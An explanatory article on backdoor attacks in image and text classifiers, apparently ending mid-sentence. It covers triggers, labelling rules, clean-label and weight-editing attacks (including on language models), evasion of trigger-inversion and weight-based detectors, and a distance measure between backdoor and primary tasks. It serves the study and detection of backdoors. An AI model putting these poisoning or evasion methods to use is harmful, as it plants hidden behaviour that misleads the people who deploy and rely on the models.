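# Backdoor attacks on neural network classifiers and how task similarity affects their detection

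## What a backdoor in a neural network classifier is

A backdoor in a neural network classifier is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in the model, usually during training. The model labels ordinary inputs correctly, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it returns a label the attacker chose. Researchers first demonstrated this in 2017 on handwritten digits, road signs and faces, and later on text, audio and malware. Accuracy tests on ordinary data do not reveal a backdoor, so researchers have published many papers on finding and removing them. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025 in *SoK*, a review of how researchers evaluate such defences.

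### How a classifier learns

A classifier sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, for example photographs of road signs into "stop", "speed limit" and "warning", or film reviews into "positive" and "negative". A neural network takes the input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one probability per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. If a photograph yields 0.95 for "stop", 0.04 for "speed limit" and 0.01 for "warning", the model predicts "stop".

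Nobody writes the weights by hand. A developer collects a training set of inputs with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the predictions lie from the labels. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, one of the two papers that introduced backdoor attacks on neural networks, write the aim of training as

$$\Theta^* = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\left(F_{\Theta}(x_i), z_i\right)$$

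Here $x_i$ is one of the $S$ training inputs, $z_i$ is its label, $F_\Theta$ is the network with weights $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. In practice the algorithm finds a good solution rather than the best one. The developer then checks the model's accuracy on a validation set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training.

Every possible input is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel. The trained model divides this space into regions, one or more for each label. The decision boundary is the border between these regions, where the two highest probabilities are equal. The sum above includes only the training examples, so the boundary's position depends on those examples and their labels, and anyone who can alter them can move it.

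### Triggers and target labels

Altering the training examples is called data poisoning. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines it as an attack in which the adversary controls a subset of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. In the simplest backdoor attack, the poisoned samples share a pattern and carry a false label. Suppose an attacker adds a yellow sticker to some training photographs of stop signs and labels them "speed limit". During training, the model learns to associate the sticker with the false label because doing so reduces the loss on these photographs. When a car's camera later films a real stop sign with a yellow sticker, the model outputs "speed limit".

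The sticker is the trigger. The trigger function $A$ adds the trigger to an ordinary input $x$, producing a triggered input $A(x)$. "Speed limit" is the target label, $t$. "Stop" is the source class, the true class of the inputs that the attacker wants misclassified. Some backdoors work on a single source class, while others make the classifier assign the target label to any triggered input. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered.

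The same terms apply to text. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, attacked a model that classifies film reviews. Before the attack, the model gave a test sentence calling a film "lifeless" a 0.10% probability of being positive. After the attack, it gave the same sentence a 100% probability when the rare string "cf" was inserted. The string has to be rare because a common word such as "the" would set off the backdoor in unrelated reviews, where somebody would notice, and later training on ordinary text would probably overwrite its effect.

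Two numbers measure how well an attack has worked. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target label, and clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that it classifies correctly. Kurita and colleagues computed their version of the ASR on negative reviews alone, since a positive review with "cf" in it would count as a success even if the backdoor did nothing. Even a benign model, one without a backdoor, assigned 4.2% of the triggered negative reviews to "positive" through ordinary error. When the attackers knew which dataset the victim would use for the final training, their method reached an ASR of 100%, with a clean accuracy of 93.1% against 92.9% for the benign model.

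A similar difficulty affects the definition of a backdoor itself. Researchers commonly write it as $f_b(A(x)) = t$, where $f_b$ is the backdoored model and $t$ is not the true label of $x$. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, point out that this lets in a trivial case. Let the "trigger function" swap the photograph of a stop sign for a photograph of a speed-limit sign. Every honest model then satisfies the formula. They therefore add a condition on the benign model $f_P$:

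$$f_b(A(x)) = t, \quad \text{where } f_P(x) \neq t \text{ and } f_P(A(x)) \neq t$$

Under this definition, a backdoor is a difference in how two models, the backdoored one and its benign counterpart, classify the same triggered input. One therefore cannot identify a backdoor from a single model's outputs.

### Adversarial examples and ordinary poisoning

Stickers can also fool a model that nobody has tampered with. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white strips on a real stop sign in a pattern that resembled graffiti. A normally trained classifier gave the wrong label they had chosen for every image taken in the laboratory and for 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. Such an input is called an adversarial example. To make one, the attacker searches for a change that moves the input across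 one of the finished model's existing decision boundaries. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first, and training then moves the boundary to fit it.

This gives the backdoor attacker a freer choice of pattern. In the longer 2019 version of *BadNets*, Gu, Liu and colleagues report that their attack worked with every sticker they tried. The stickers had much less effect on a benign model. A yellow square lowered the benign model's average accuracy on road signs from 90.0% to 82.0%, presumably because it covered part of the sign. A model with a backdoor designed to cause any wrong answer when the square was present classified only 1.3% of the signs with the square correctly. However, the attacker must control both the training data and the test data. According to NIST, backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require this.

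Poisoning without a trigger is older, and much of it aims only to make a model useless. In one early attack that NIST describes, attackers put long runs of words from legitimate mail into spam, and the spam filter that learned from it began to reject legitimate mail as well. Model owners usually notice such attacks because they measure accuracy anyway and see it drop. Gu and colleagues make the same point about an attack on collaborative training. Poisoning 10% of the data made the model misclassify one class 99% of the time, which any validation set with examples of that class would have exposed. A backdoor attacker, by contrast, needs the model's accuracy on clean data to look normal.

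### The BadNets experiments

Gu and colleagues began with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and a small network that classified 99.5% of them correctly. The trigger was either a single bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. They copied a random portion of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, changed the copies' labels and trained the network on the enlarged set. They did this for all 90 pairs of source and target digits. With the single-pixel trigger, the backdoored models made errors on 0.45% to 0.67% of clean images, compared with 0.5% for the benign model, and failed to give the target label for at most 0.09% of triggered images. A harder variant, in which the trigger made the network label each digit as the next one, succeeded more than 99% of the time.

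The attack already worked when 10% of the training images were poisoned. As that share rose to 50%, errors on triggered images became less common and errors on clean images became more common.

The second experiment used 8,612 photographs of US traffic signs in three broad classes. The triggers were about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack was meant to make the classifier label stop signs as speed-limit signs.

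| Trigger | Clean accuracy, average over classes | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs classified as speed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (benign model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | n/a |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The averages would probably satisfy a user who checked nothing else, although the bomb trigger lowered average accuracy by almost three points. The middle column shows that accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs, the target class, fell by between 3.6 and 12 points. Some of this may be chance, since there was only one model per trigger, but a backdoor that doesn't change average accuracy can still reduce accuracy on its target class. The researchers also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

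In the digit networks, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. The road-sign networks had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that extract visual features) were active only when the trigger was present.

Those neurons explain the result of the third experiment, in which a user downloads the backdoored US model and retrains its final layers on clean photographs of Swedish signs. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The Swedish model classified 74.9% of clean signs and 61.6% of triggered ones correctly, whereas a model derived from a benign US network scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract matches a stronger version of the attack, in which the researchers amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger. Accuracy then fell to 45.1% on triggered signs and 68.3%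 on clean ones. The attack in this experiment had no target label and only caused mistakes.

### Who attacks, and what the defender holds

The weakest attacker can only contribute data. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, the other founding paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) assumed an insider who knows neither the model nor the rest of the training set. They added about 50 poisoned photographs to a face-recognition dataset of some 600,000 and achieved an ASR above 90%. In one demonstration the trigger was a pair of reading glasses, which let different wearers pass as the same target person. Text classifiers are also vulnerable. In *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), the trigger was the title of a James Bond film. Fifty poisoned examples, none containing the title, in a training set of about 67,000 caused the model to classify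 49% of negative test examples with the title as positive. Accuracy on other examples fell by no more than 0.1 points.

An outside trainer can do far more, because it can change the data, the training settings or the weights themselves. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a network design to a cloud service and accepts the returned weights if validation accuracy is high enough. A supplier of pretrained models has the same freedom at first but loses control when the customer trains the model further, as with the Swedish road signs and Kurita and colleagues' film reviews.

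It is hard to say how often these attacks happen outside laboratories. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in practice and lists a few documented cases, including attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter and the malware service VirusTotal. Nothing in its account suggests that any of these cases involved a planted trigger.

Defenders differ just as much in what they can access. Tang and colleagues assume a defender with full access to the model and a few clean inputs, and sometimes also a large mixed set in which a small, unknown subset carries the trigger. The defender in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) likewise has the weights and a small clean dataset. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the defender runs the training but has no clean data, only the suspect training set.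 In *ArcGen* (2025), the defender can only submit inputs and read the output probabilities, but has a general idea of what the training data looked like.

Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed start from a finished model. That is often all a defender has, because organisations take models from vendors and public repositories and rarely see how they were trained, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. The detector in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examines only the weights of the last layer and uses no data. It caught 97.17% of the backdoored models in a collection of more than 5,000, with false alarms on 0.95% of benign ones. Such results may not carry over to other settings. Reese and colleagues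 found that a technique that works for images often fails for text, and over 73% of the defences in Abad and colleagues' review were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of very small images.

### Two jobs in one network

Gu and colleagues describe what the attacker wants as two networks side by side, one that classifies the input and one that detects the trigger, with a final step that overrides the classifier whenever the trigger is present. The attacker cannot deliver this because the user has fixed the network's design and would notice an extra part, so a single set of weights has to do both jobs.

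Tang and colleagues use "primary task" for what a benign model learns and "backdoor task" for what the attacker wants the backdoored model to learn, on ordinary and triggered inputs together. Detecting a backdoor means distinguishing a model that performs the primary task from one that performs the backdoor task, which presumably becomes harder as the two tasks become more similar. Making them more similar may also have drawbacks for the attacker, such as a lower success rate.

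## How triggers and target labels are built into image and text classifiers

An attacker who builds a backdoor makes two separate choices: the trigger function $A$ and a labelling rule $\eta$, which determines the label that a triggered input should get. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *PASTA*, a paper on attacking image classifiers, write the two as separate functions. Poisoning a training example with input $x$ and true label $y$ then means

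$$(x, y) \;\rightarrow\; (A(x), \eta(y))$$

An attacker can choose the trigger independently of the label change it causes. The same yellow sticker can make a classifier label every road sign "speed limit", or only stop signs, and a tint or a reflection can also make it label stop signs as speed-limit signs. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) likewise classifies image attacks separately by trigger, by label, and by the stage at which the attacker intervenes.

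### Triggers in images

A computer stores an image as an array of numbers, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. The simplest trigger function replaces some of these numbers with a fixed pattern:

$$A(x) = (1 - M) \odot x + M \odot D$$

$D$ is the pattern, $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones with the same shape as the image, and $\odot$ multiplies two arrays position by position. The pattern replaces the original pixels where the mask is 1 and leaves them unchanged where it is 0. The single bright pixel and the stickers in *BadNets* fit this formula, and so do the glasses that Chen and colleagues added to faces, with a mask of 0 wherever the face shows through.

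Chen and colleagues also introduced blending, which mixes a faint copy of the pattern into the whole image:

$$A(x) = (1 - r)\,x + r\,D$$

The blend ratio $r$ lies between 0 and 1. With $r = 0.1$, a pixel of brightness 0.60 under a white pattern pixel becomes $0.9 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.64$. The patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. A third variant blended the glasses into the face only where the glasses would sit. This is equivalent to using the patch formula with fractions in the mask. The glasses were faint in the poisoned training photographs and fully visible at test time, and the attack still worked, so the trigger can look different in training and in use.

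Definitions of a trigger differ in how small the change to the input must be. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, require that the triggered input $A(x)$ lie within a small distance of $x$ and that the model assign it the target label with probability close to 1. Blending meets the distance condition easily because no pixel changes by more than $r$. A patch can change a pixel from black to white, so it counts as small only under a measure that accounts for how few pixels change. The definition from Tang and colleagues, which compares the backdoored model with a benign one, has no distance condition.

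A warping trigger shifts the image's pixels slightly, as if the picture were printed on rubber and stretched, without adding anything to it. The change therefore differs from image to image, with almost none in a clear sky and much more along the edge of a wing. Abad and colleagues note that, for such triggers, one can't always name a distance measure under which the change is small, even if a person would hardly see it.

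Other trigger functions imitate effects that a camera might produce. NIST describes an attack whose trigger is a natural-looking reflection, as in a photograph taken through a window. Another adds a sine wave across the image, which slightly varies the background brightness. Reese and colleagues used colour filters, such as a sepia tone, in a programme that trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Many detectors search for a compact patch, but a filter covers the whole picture. Some of the programme's other triggers worked only in one place, such as the bottom left of the object, or only in one colour, so that only a red polygon, for example, set off the backdoor.

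Composite triggers are made of natural content. In the attack that Tang and colleagues examined, the attacker mixes two ordinary images from particular classes into one and trains the model to give the mixture the target label. The attack is meant to defeat detectors that inspect the weights, because the model can recognise the mixture with features that a benign model also uses. But the mixture looks unlike anything in the original data.

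All of these trigger functions apply one pattern or one rule to every image. With a sample-specific trigger, a second neural network generates a different pattern for each image, and a pattern made for one image should have no effect on another. Another version uses steganography to hide a string of text in the image's pixels. Attackers use such triggers to evade trigger inversion, a defence that searches for one small change that makes the classifier assign many inputs the same label.

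Tang and colleagues measured how much several of these triggers change images from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. They used Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes, which cannot exceed about 55 for images of this size. The average distance was 2.37 for a patch, 2.72 for a wave, 5.96 for a sample-specific trigger and 17.37 for a composite. They attribute the sample-specific figure to the amount of information the trigger has to carry, since the model must learn a relation between image and pattern instead of a single pattern.

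Recent papers mostly vary and combine these forms. Liu and colleagues attack vision transformers, which cut an image into square tiles and relate the tiles to one another. Their trigger works in whichever tile the attacker puts it. *A4O* (2025) applies several types of trigger to the same image and treats the result as one trigger function. Detectors need to work against this variety of triggers. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested theirs on 21 types of attack in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*.

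### Triggers in text

The first text triggers were strings inserted into the input. Attackers have used rare strings, such as Kurita and colleagues' "cf", and fixed sentences. *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) gives the example "I watched this movie", which would not seem out of place in a film review. Reese and colleagues found that random words rarely set off the backdoor by accident, but readers are more likely to notice them. They also found that common phrases attract less attention, but ordinary users may type them and set off the backdoor without meaning to.

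Later attacks rewrite the whole text, so no particular word reveals the trigger. According to *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), attacks moved from inserted words to sentence structure and style in 2021. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes the structural attack, in which a paraphrasing model rewrites each poisoned example in the same uncommon form: a subordinate clause, a comma, a subject, a predicate and a full stop. "The film bored me" might become "When I watched it, the film bored me." The trigger is the order of the parts, which sentences with entirely different words can share.

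To build a style trigger, the attacker has a model rewrite text in the style of the Bible or Shakespeare, and the classifier learns to associate that style with the target label. General-purpose language models can now do the rewriting. *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) uses them to produce six styles, adding informal, legal and "structure" to the familiar Bible, poetry and Shakespeare. An informal or legal tone is much more ordinary than biblical English, so readers are less likely to find it odd, but it probably also appears more often in unaltered text.

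The trigger can also consist of several ordinary words. The BITE attack picks words that already occur more often under one label than under others, then adds them to the poisoned texts using substitutions and insertions that a language model suggests.

A small change is hard to define for text. Raising every pixel of an image by one part in 255 produces another valid image that looks the same, but the word "film" can't be moved one part in 255 of the way to "cf". Counting the words that differ is a poor measure because inserting "not" can reverse the meaning of a review, while a good paraphrase changes nearly every word and keeps the meaning. A measure of similarity in meaning could rate a review in biblical English as close to the original, even though any reader would find it strange. According to NIST, poisoned text is harder to construct than poisoned images because text is discrete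 and its meaning must be preserved.

Researchers tend to judge how subtle a text trigger is by asking people. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) counts a text attack as subtle if its poisoned examples look inconspicuous to human readers and are hard to detect. Earlier attacks often fail this test. Inserting a fixed sentence into a review can break the grammar, rewriting text to fit a set sentence structure can lose part of the content, and one attack that uses a language model leaves hashtags in the text. The paper's own triggers use a single attribute of a style, because a whole style such as biblical English changes tone, vocabulary and structure at once.

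### Labelling rules

A labelling rule assigns an intended label to triggered inputs of each class. Three rules account for most of the literature.

| Rule | Label for a triggered input of true class $y$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All-to-one | $t$, whatever $y$ is | Any sign with a sticker becomes "speed limit" |
| One-to-one | $t$ if $y$ is the source class $s$, otherwise $y$ | Only stop signs with a sticker become "speed limit" |
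| All-to-all | A target chosen separately for each $y$ | Each digit with a bright pixel becomes the next digit |

Researchers call a backdoor source-agnostic if it follows the all-to-one rule and source-specific if it works on one source class. According to *BadPatches* (2025), the type depends on which examples the attacker poisons. If the attacker poisons examples from many classes, the model learns to connect the trigger with the target label whatever else the image shows. For a source-specific backdoor, the attacker poisons only examples from the source class.

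A backdoor meant for one class may also affect others if the trigger appears only on that class during training. For example, a model trained with a sticker only on stop signs labelled "speed limit" could learn to give that label to anything with the sticker. Reese and colleagues therefore also put the trigger on images of other classes and left those labels correct, so the model had to take both the trigger and the class into account. They also trained models with up to four triggers, and one source class could have two targets, for example with a red polygon leading to one label and a blue polygon to another.

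Tang and colleagues express the difference through the backdoor region $\mathcal{B}$, the set of ordinary inputs on which adding the trigger changes the prediction to the target label. With $f_P$ for the benign model and $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of all inputs, the region of a source-agnostic backdoor is

$$\mathcal{B} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f_P(x) \neq t \text{ and } f_P(A(x)) \neq t\}$$

and that of a source-specific backdoor is

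$$\mathcal{B} = \{x \in \mathcal{X} : f_P(x) = s \text{ and } f_P(A(x)) \neq t\}$$

Source-agnostic and source-specific backdoors both exclude inputs that the trigger would push into the target class even without a backdoor. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, a source-agnostic backdoor covers roughly nine tenths of all inputs, and a source-specific one covers roughly a tenth. The backdoored model should classify triggered inputs outside $\mathcal{B}$, the set of inputs the backdoor covers, exactly as a benign model would.

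These formulas have a single target $t$, so they don't directly describe an all-to-all backdoor, in which each source class has its own target (*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, 2025). An all-to-all backdoor can be treated as a set of source-specific backdoors that share a trigger. The model must still recognise a triggered input's original class, because that class determines which wrong label to return.

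### Changed labels and labels that still look right

In the attacks on digits and road signs, the attacker changes the label of each poisoned example to the target label, which researchers call dirty-label poisoning. Labeling a stop sign "speed limit" strongly pushes the model to rely on the sticker, since nothing else in the image fits the label. *Checkerboard* (2026) notes a drawback for the attacker, which is that anyone who looks at the image can see that the label is wrong.

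Consistent-label poisoning, which most papers call clean-label, avoids a mismatch between an example and its label. The attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class and leaves their labels unchanged. To make a model classify stop signs as speed-limit signs, the attacker would put the trigger sticker on genuine speed-limit signs in the training data. The model may learn to associate the sticker with the "speed limit" label, and at test time the attacker puts the sticker on a stop sign.

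Some attackers cannot choose the labels for their poisoned examples because somebody else assigns them. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit files to a shared platform and antivirus software labels them. Reese and colleagues built such backdoors into classifiers that use 135 numerical properties, such as the page count, to classify PDF files as harmless or malicious. They set some of these properties to fixed values in a portion of the harmless files and kept the label "harmless". The aim was to make the classifier also accept malicious files with those values.

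Consistent labels make the backdoor harder to learn. A model can correctly classify a real speed-limit sign without the sticker, so it gains little from learning to rely on the sticker. According to NIST, these attacks typically need more poisoned examples for this or similar reasons. Some attackers put the trigger on images that are hard to classify, where it helps the model more. Others compute a trigger that suits the task. *Checkerboard* compares ten earlier consistent-label attacks, nine of which need a learning step to design the trigger. Its own trigger comes from a formula and requires no learning or data.

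The same approach works for text. *Strategic Sample Selection* tests consistent-label versions of attacks whose triggers are inserted words, inserted sentences, sentence structure or style. It also tests BITE, which never changes labels.

Attackers can also plant a backdoor by changing only the labels of training images. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) studies this attack, in which the attacker selects some images from outside the target class and gives them the target label. The training set contains no trigger. The attacker applies the trigger only at test time, using a generator that modifies an image so that the model returns the target label. Presumably this change has to reproduce something the relabelled images had in common. A defender who searches the training images for a sticker or a tint will find nothing,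 although the wrong labels are visible.

### How training on mixed data produces both behaviours

In the standard attack, the victim trains on clean and poisoned examples together. Liu and colleagues write the aim of this training as one sum with two parts, here in the notation used for ordinary training:

$$\min_{\Theta} \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_c} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(x), y\right) + \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_p} \mathcal{L}\left(F_\Theta(A(x)), \eta(y)\right)$$

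$\mathcal{D}_c$ contains the clean examples and $\mathcal{D}_p$ contains those the attacker selected for poisoning. The algorithm treats both sets the same way. The model learns to classify correctly from the clean examples and to output the label $\eta(y)$ when the trigger is present from the poisoned ones. It can do both only by responding to the trigger, because a stop sign with a sticker looks almost the same as one without it, apart from the sticker itself.

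An experiment by Tang and colleagues shows how strong this pressure is. The CIFAR-10 training set contains 50,000 photographs, 5,000 in each of ten classes. Tang and colleagues chose class 1, automobiles, as the source and class 0, airplanes, as the target, and injected 500 triggered examples into the source class. If these were added to the original images rather than replacing some of them, the model trains on 5,500 pictures of automobiles, 5,000 labeled "automobile" and 500 labeled "airplane".

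Suppose first that the model cannot see the trigger. All 5,500 pictures then look like ordinary automobiles, and one in eleven has the label "airplane". The usual loss for an example is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to its label. The best the model can do is give every automobile a probability of 1/11 for "airplane" and 10/11 for "automobile", which produces a total loss of

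$$500 \ln 11 + 5{,}000 \ln 1.1 \approx 1{,}675$$

A model that ignored the trigger would still classify every automobile correctly, with or without the trigger, so the attack would fail. A model that responds to the trigger can give each picture's label a probability close to 1, which brings this loss close to zero. Training therefore adjusts the weights to detect the trigger. Such weights are easy to find because the trigger is the same simple pattern in all 500 pictures.

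*BadPatches* describes a backdoor as a shortcut between the trigger and the target label, which the model learns alongside the ordinary task. According to Abad and colleagues, the trigger shifts the features of many different images in a similar direction, into the region that the last layer assigns to the target label. Other patterns can cause the same shift, and the researchers found some that activated the same backdoor even though they looked different from the trigger used in training.

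Tang and colleagues use $\beta$ for how often triggered inputs occur in the backdoor task compared with their ordinary counterparts. Here $\beta = 500/5{,}000 = 0.1$. They define the poisoning rate, the share of poisoned pictures among all the automobiles, as $\beta/(1+\beta)$, which is 1/11 or 9.1% in this case. At $\beta = 1$, half of the automobiles would carry the trigger. The patch attack became much less successful as they lowered $\beta$ to as little as 0.005, or 25 pictures.

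Other papers use different denominators for the poisoning rate. The 500 added pictures make up 1.0% of the whole training set. The clean-image study divides the number of altered examples by the number of images outside the target class, so relabelling 500 of those 45,000 images would give a rate of 1.1%. An attack with a poisoning rate of 1% may therefore be much weaker than this one or about as strong, depending on what the percentage refers to.

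### Supplying data, controlling training and editing weights

These attacks require only access to the training data. Attackers who supply data choose the trigger function and, unless someone else assigns the labels, the labelling rule. They can't choose the network, the loss or the number of training steps, so the attack works only if ordinary training picks up the trigger. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) calls poisoning the common way to introduce a backdoor and treats control over training or over a finished model as a more complex threat.

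An attacker who controls training can add terms to the loss. Liu and colleagues describe an attack that uses an extra loss term to make the hidden features of clean and triggered images similar, which an attacker who only supplied images could not do. Tang and colleagues assume throughout that the attacker controls training. Even the simple attacks in *BadNets* sometimes benefited from this control, since Gu and colleagues had to change the learning rate or batch size in some of the digit experiments before training converged.

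An attacker can control training without running it. NIST lists source code as a separate target, including the open-source libraries that developers use. Yu and colleagues mention attacks that alter the code that computes the loss, so a developer who runs that code on clean data could still get a backdoored model.

Other attackers change the weights of a finished model directly. Reese and colleagues describe BadEdit, which its inventors tested on language models with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters. It builds on the finding that certain layers work like a lookup table, in which one part recognises a subject and another supplies what the model has learned about it. BadEdit changes an entry in this table so that a rare word leads to the attacker's output. It needed 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts, and its success rate on text classification was often close to 100%, with little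 loss of accuracy. For image classifiers, Yu and colleagues cite an attack that inserts a backdoor into a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds, without data or retraining.

An attacker can also build a backdoor into the network's structure instead of its weights. Reese and colleagues did not test these backdoors because a buyer can compare the structure with the published design and ask about any difference. A buyer cannot check edited weights this way without the original model, and searching the training data would not help either, because the attacker never poisoned it.

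## How the distance between the backdoor task and the primary task is measured

Whether an attacker poisons data, controls training or edits weights, the result is one network that has to do two tasks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, treat this as multi-task learning, in which a developer trains one network for several tasks. Such a network normally has shared early layers and a separate output layer for each task. For example, one output layer might give a road sign's type and another its condition. A backdoored classifier has a single output layer. When an input carries the trigger, the correct label and the attacker's label differ, and the network can return only one.

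Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call a model $\theta^*$ backdoored if

$$\theta^*(x) = y \;\text{ for inputs without the trigger}, \qquad \theta^*(x^*) = y^* \;\text{ for inputs with it}$$

Here $y$ is the correct label and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants, which must come from the same list. The two tasks conflict on every input with the trigger, so these inputs can make up only a small share of the model's normal inputs. Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label every film review that mentions a certain name as positive. Some reviews already contain the name, so nobody has to insert it. But if half of all reviews contained it, no model could apply the attacker's rule and still be accurate on reviews in general.

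This definition separates the two tasks but does not measure how much they differ. Tang and colleagues provide such a measure. They also define the backdoor task more broadly, to include ordinary inputs as well as triggered ones, which allows a direct comparison with the primary task.

### Why wrong answers are not enough

Reese and colleagues explain why a simpler approach, counting a model's wrong answers on triggered inputs, works badly. A model that keeps misclassifying one class may have a backdoor, or its developers may have trained it poorly. If a patch on the image changes the prediction, the patch may be a planted trigger or an adversarial example that also works on a benign model. The test team in their programme tried to train models that were accurate and reasonably robust to adversarial examples, so that backdoors would stand out. Detectors still raised many false alarms, often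 because of ordinary errors.

Tang and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored model with a benign one. They also exclude triggers that would make even a benign model output the target label, such as one that replaces every photograph of a stop sign with the same photograph of a speed-limit sign.

Accepting this trigger would make that one photograph appear far more often in the backdoor task than in the primary task, so the two tasks would seem to differ even though every label in them is correct. Tang and colleagues' definition leaves all stop signs out of the backdoor region $\mathcal{B}$, so the region is empty and the distance is zero.

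### Two tasks as two distributions

Tang and colleagues describe a task as a joint distribution over inputs and labels, which assigns a probability to every input-label pair. This distribution captures both how often each input occurs and how likely each label is for that input. A trained classifier approximates only the label probabilities, not how often each input occurs.

The primary task $\mathcal{D}_P$ is the joint distribution that a benign model learns. To construct the backdoor task $\mathcal{D}_b$, Tang and colleagues start from the primary task and change only the triggered inputs. If an ordinary input $x$ in the backdoor region has a certain probability, its triggered version $A(x)$ gets $\beta$ times that probability, together with the label probabilities the attacker wants. All probabilities are then divided by a constant $Z$ so that they add up to 1:

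$$\Pr\nolimits_b(x, y) = \frac{1}{Z} \begin{cases} \beta \, \Pr(A^{-1}(x)) \, \Pr\nolimits_b(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \in A(\mathcal{B}) \\ \Pr\nolimits_P(x, y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$$Z = 1 - \Pr(A(\mathcal{B})) + \beta \Pr(\mathcal{B})$$

$A(\mathcal{B})$ is the set of triggered versions of the inputs in $\mathcal{B}$, and $A^{-1}(x)$ is the set of ordinary inputs that become $x$ when the attacker adds the trigger. A probability without a subscript refers to the primary task. In the formula for $Z$, $\Pr(A(\mathcal{B}))$ removes the triggered inputs that occur naturally, and $\beta\Pr(\mathcal{B})$ adds the triggered inputs that the attacker creates.

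The attacker only needs the target label to be more probable than the others, so its probability doesn't have to be close to 1. With two labels, 0.55 is enough to make "speed limit" the prediction. The probability the attacker chooses affects the distance between the two tasks, because a benign model may also be unsure about a triggered input.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, use a simpler model of poisoning. A share $\gamma$ of the training data comes from a backdoor distribution $P_b$ and the rest from the clean distribution $P_0$, so the whole set follows the mixture

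$$P_1 = \gamma P_b + (1 - \gamma) P_0$$

If triggered inputs never occur naturally, this mixture agrees with Tang and colleagues' construction, with $\gamma = \beta\Pr(\mathcal{B}) / (1 + \beta\Pr(\mathcal{B}))$. In the experiment with 500 triggered automobiles, $\beta$ was 0.1 and automobiles made up a tenth of the images, so $\gamma = 0.01/1.01$, or 1.0%, which matches the share of the whole training set computed earlier. If triggered inputs do occur naturally, the mixture keeps them with their correct labels alongside the attacker's copies, while Tang and colleagues' backdoor task gives all triggered inputs the attacker's label probabilities.

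### Total variation distance

To compare the two distributions, Tang and colleagues use a scoring function $h$, which gives each pair of an input and a label a number between 0 and 1. They take the average score under each task and look for the function that makes the averages differ most:

$$d(\mathcal{D}_P, \mathcal{D}_b) = \sup_{h:\, \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \to [0,1]} \left( \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_P}[h(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_b}[h(x,y)] \right)$$

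$\mathbb{E}$ is the average, and $\sup$, the supremum, is the largest value, or the limit if no single function reaches it. The best function gives a score of 1 to every pair that is more likely under the primary task and 0 to every other pair. The distance is therefore the largest difference between the probabilities that the two tasks assign to the same set of pairs.

Tang and colleagues call this the backdoor distance and give it a symbol of its own, but it is the total variation distance, a standard quantity in probability theory. Gibbs and Su (2002), in *On Choosing and Bounding Probability Metrics*, define it as this largest difference. For distributions over a countable set of outcomes, they also give an equivalent sum:

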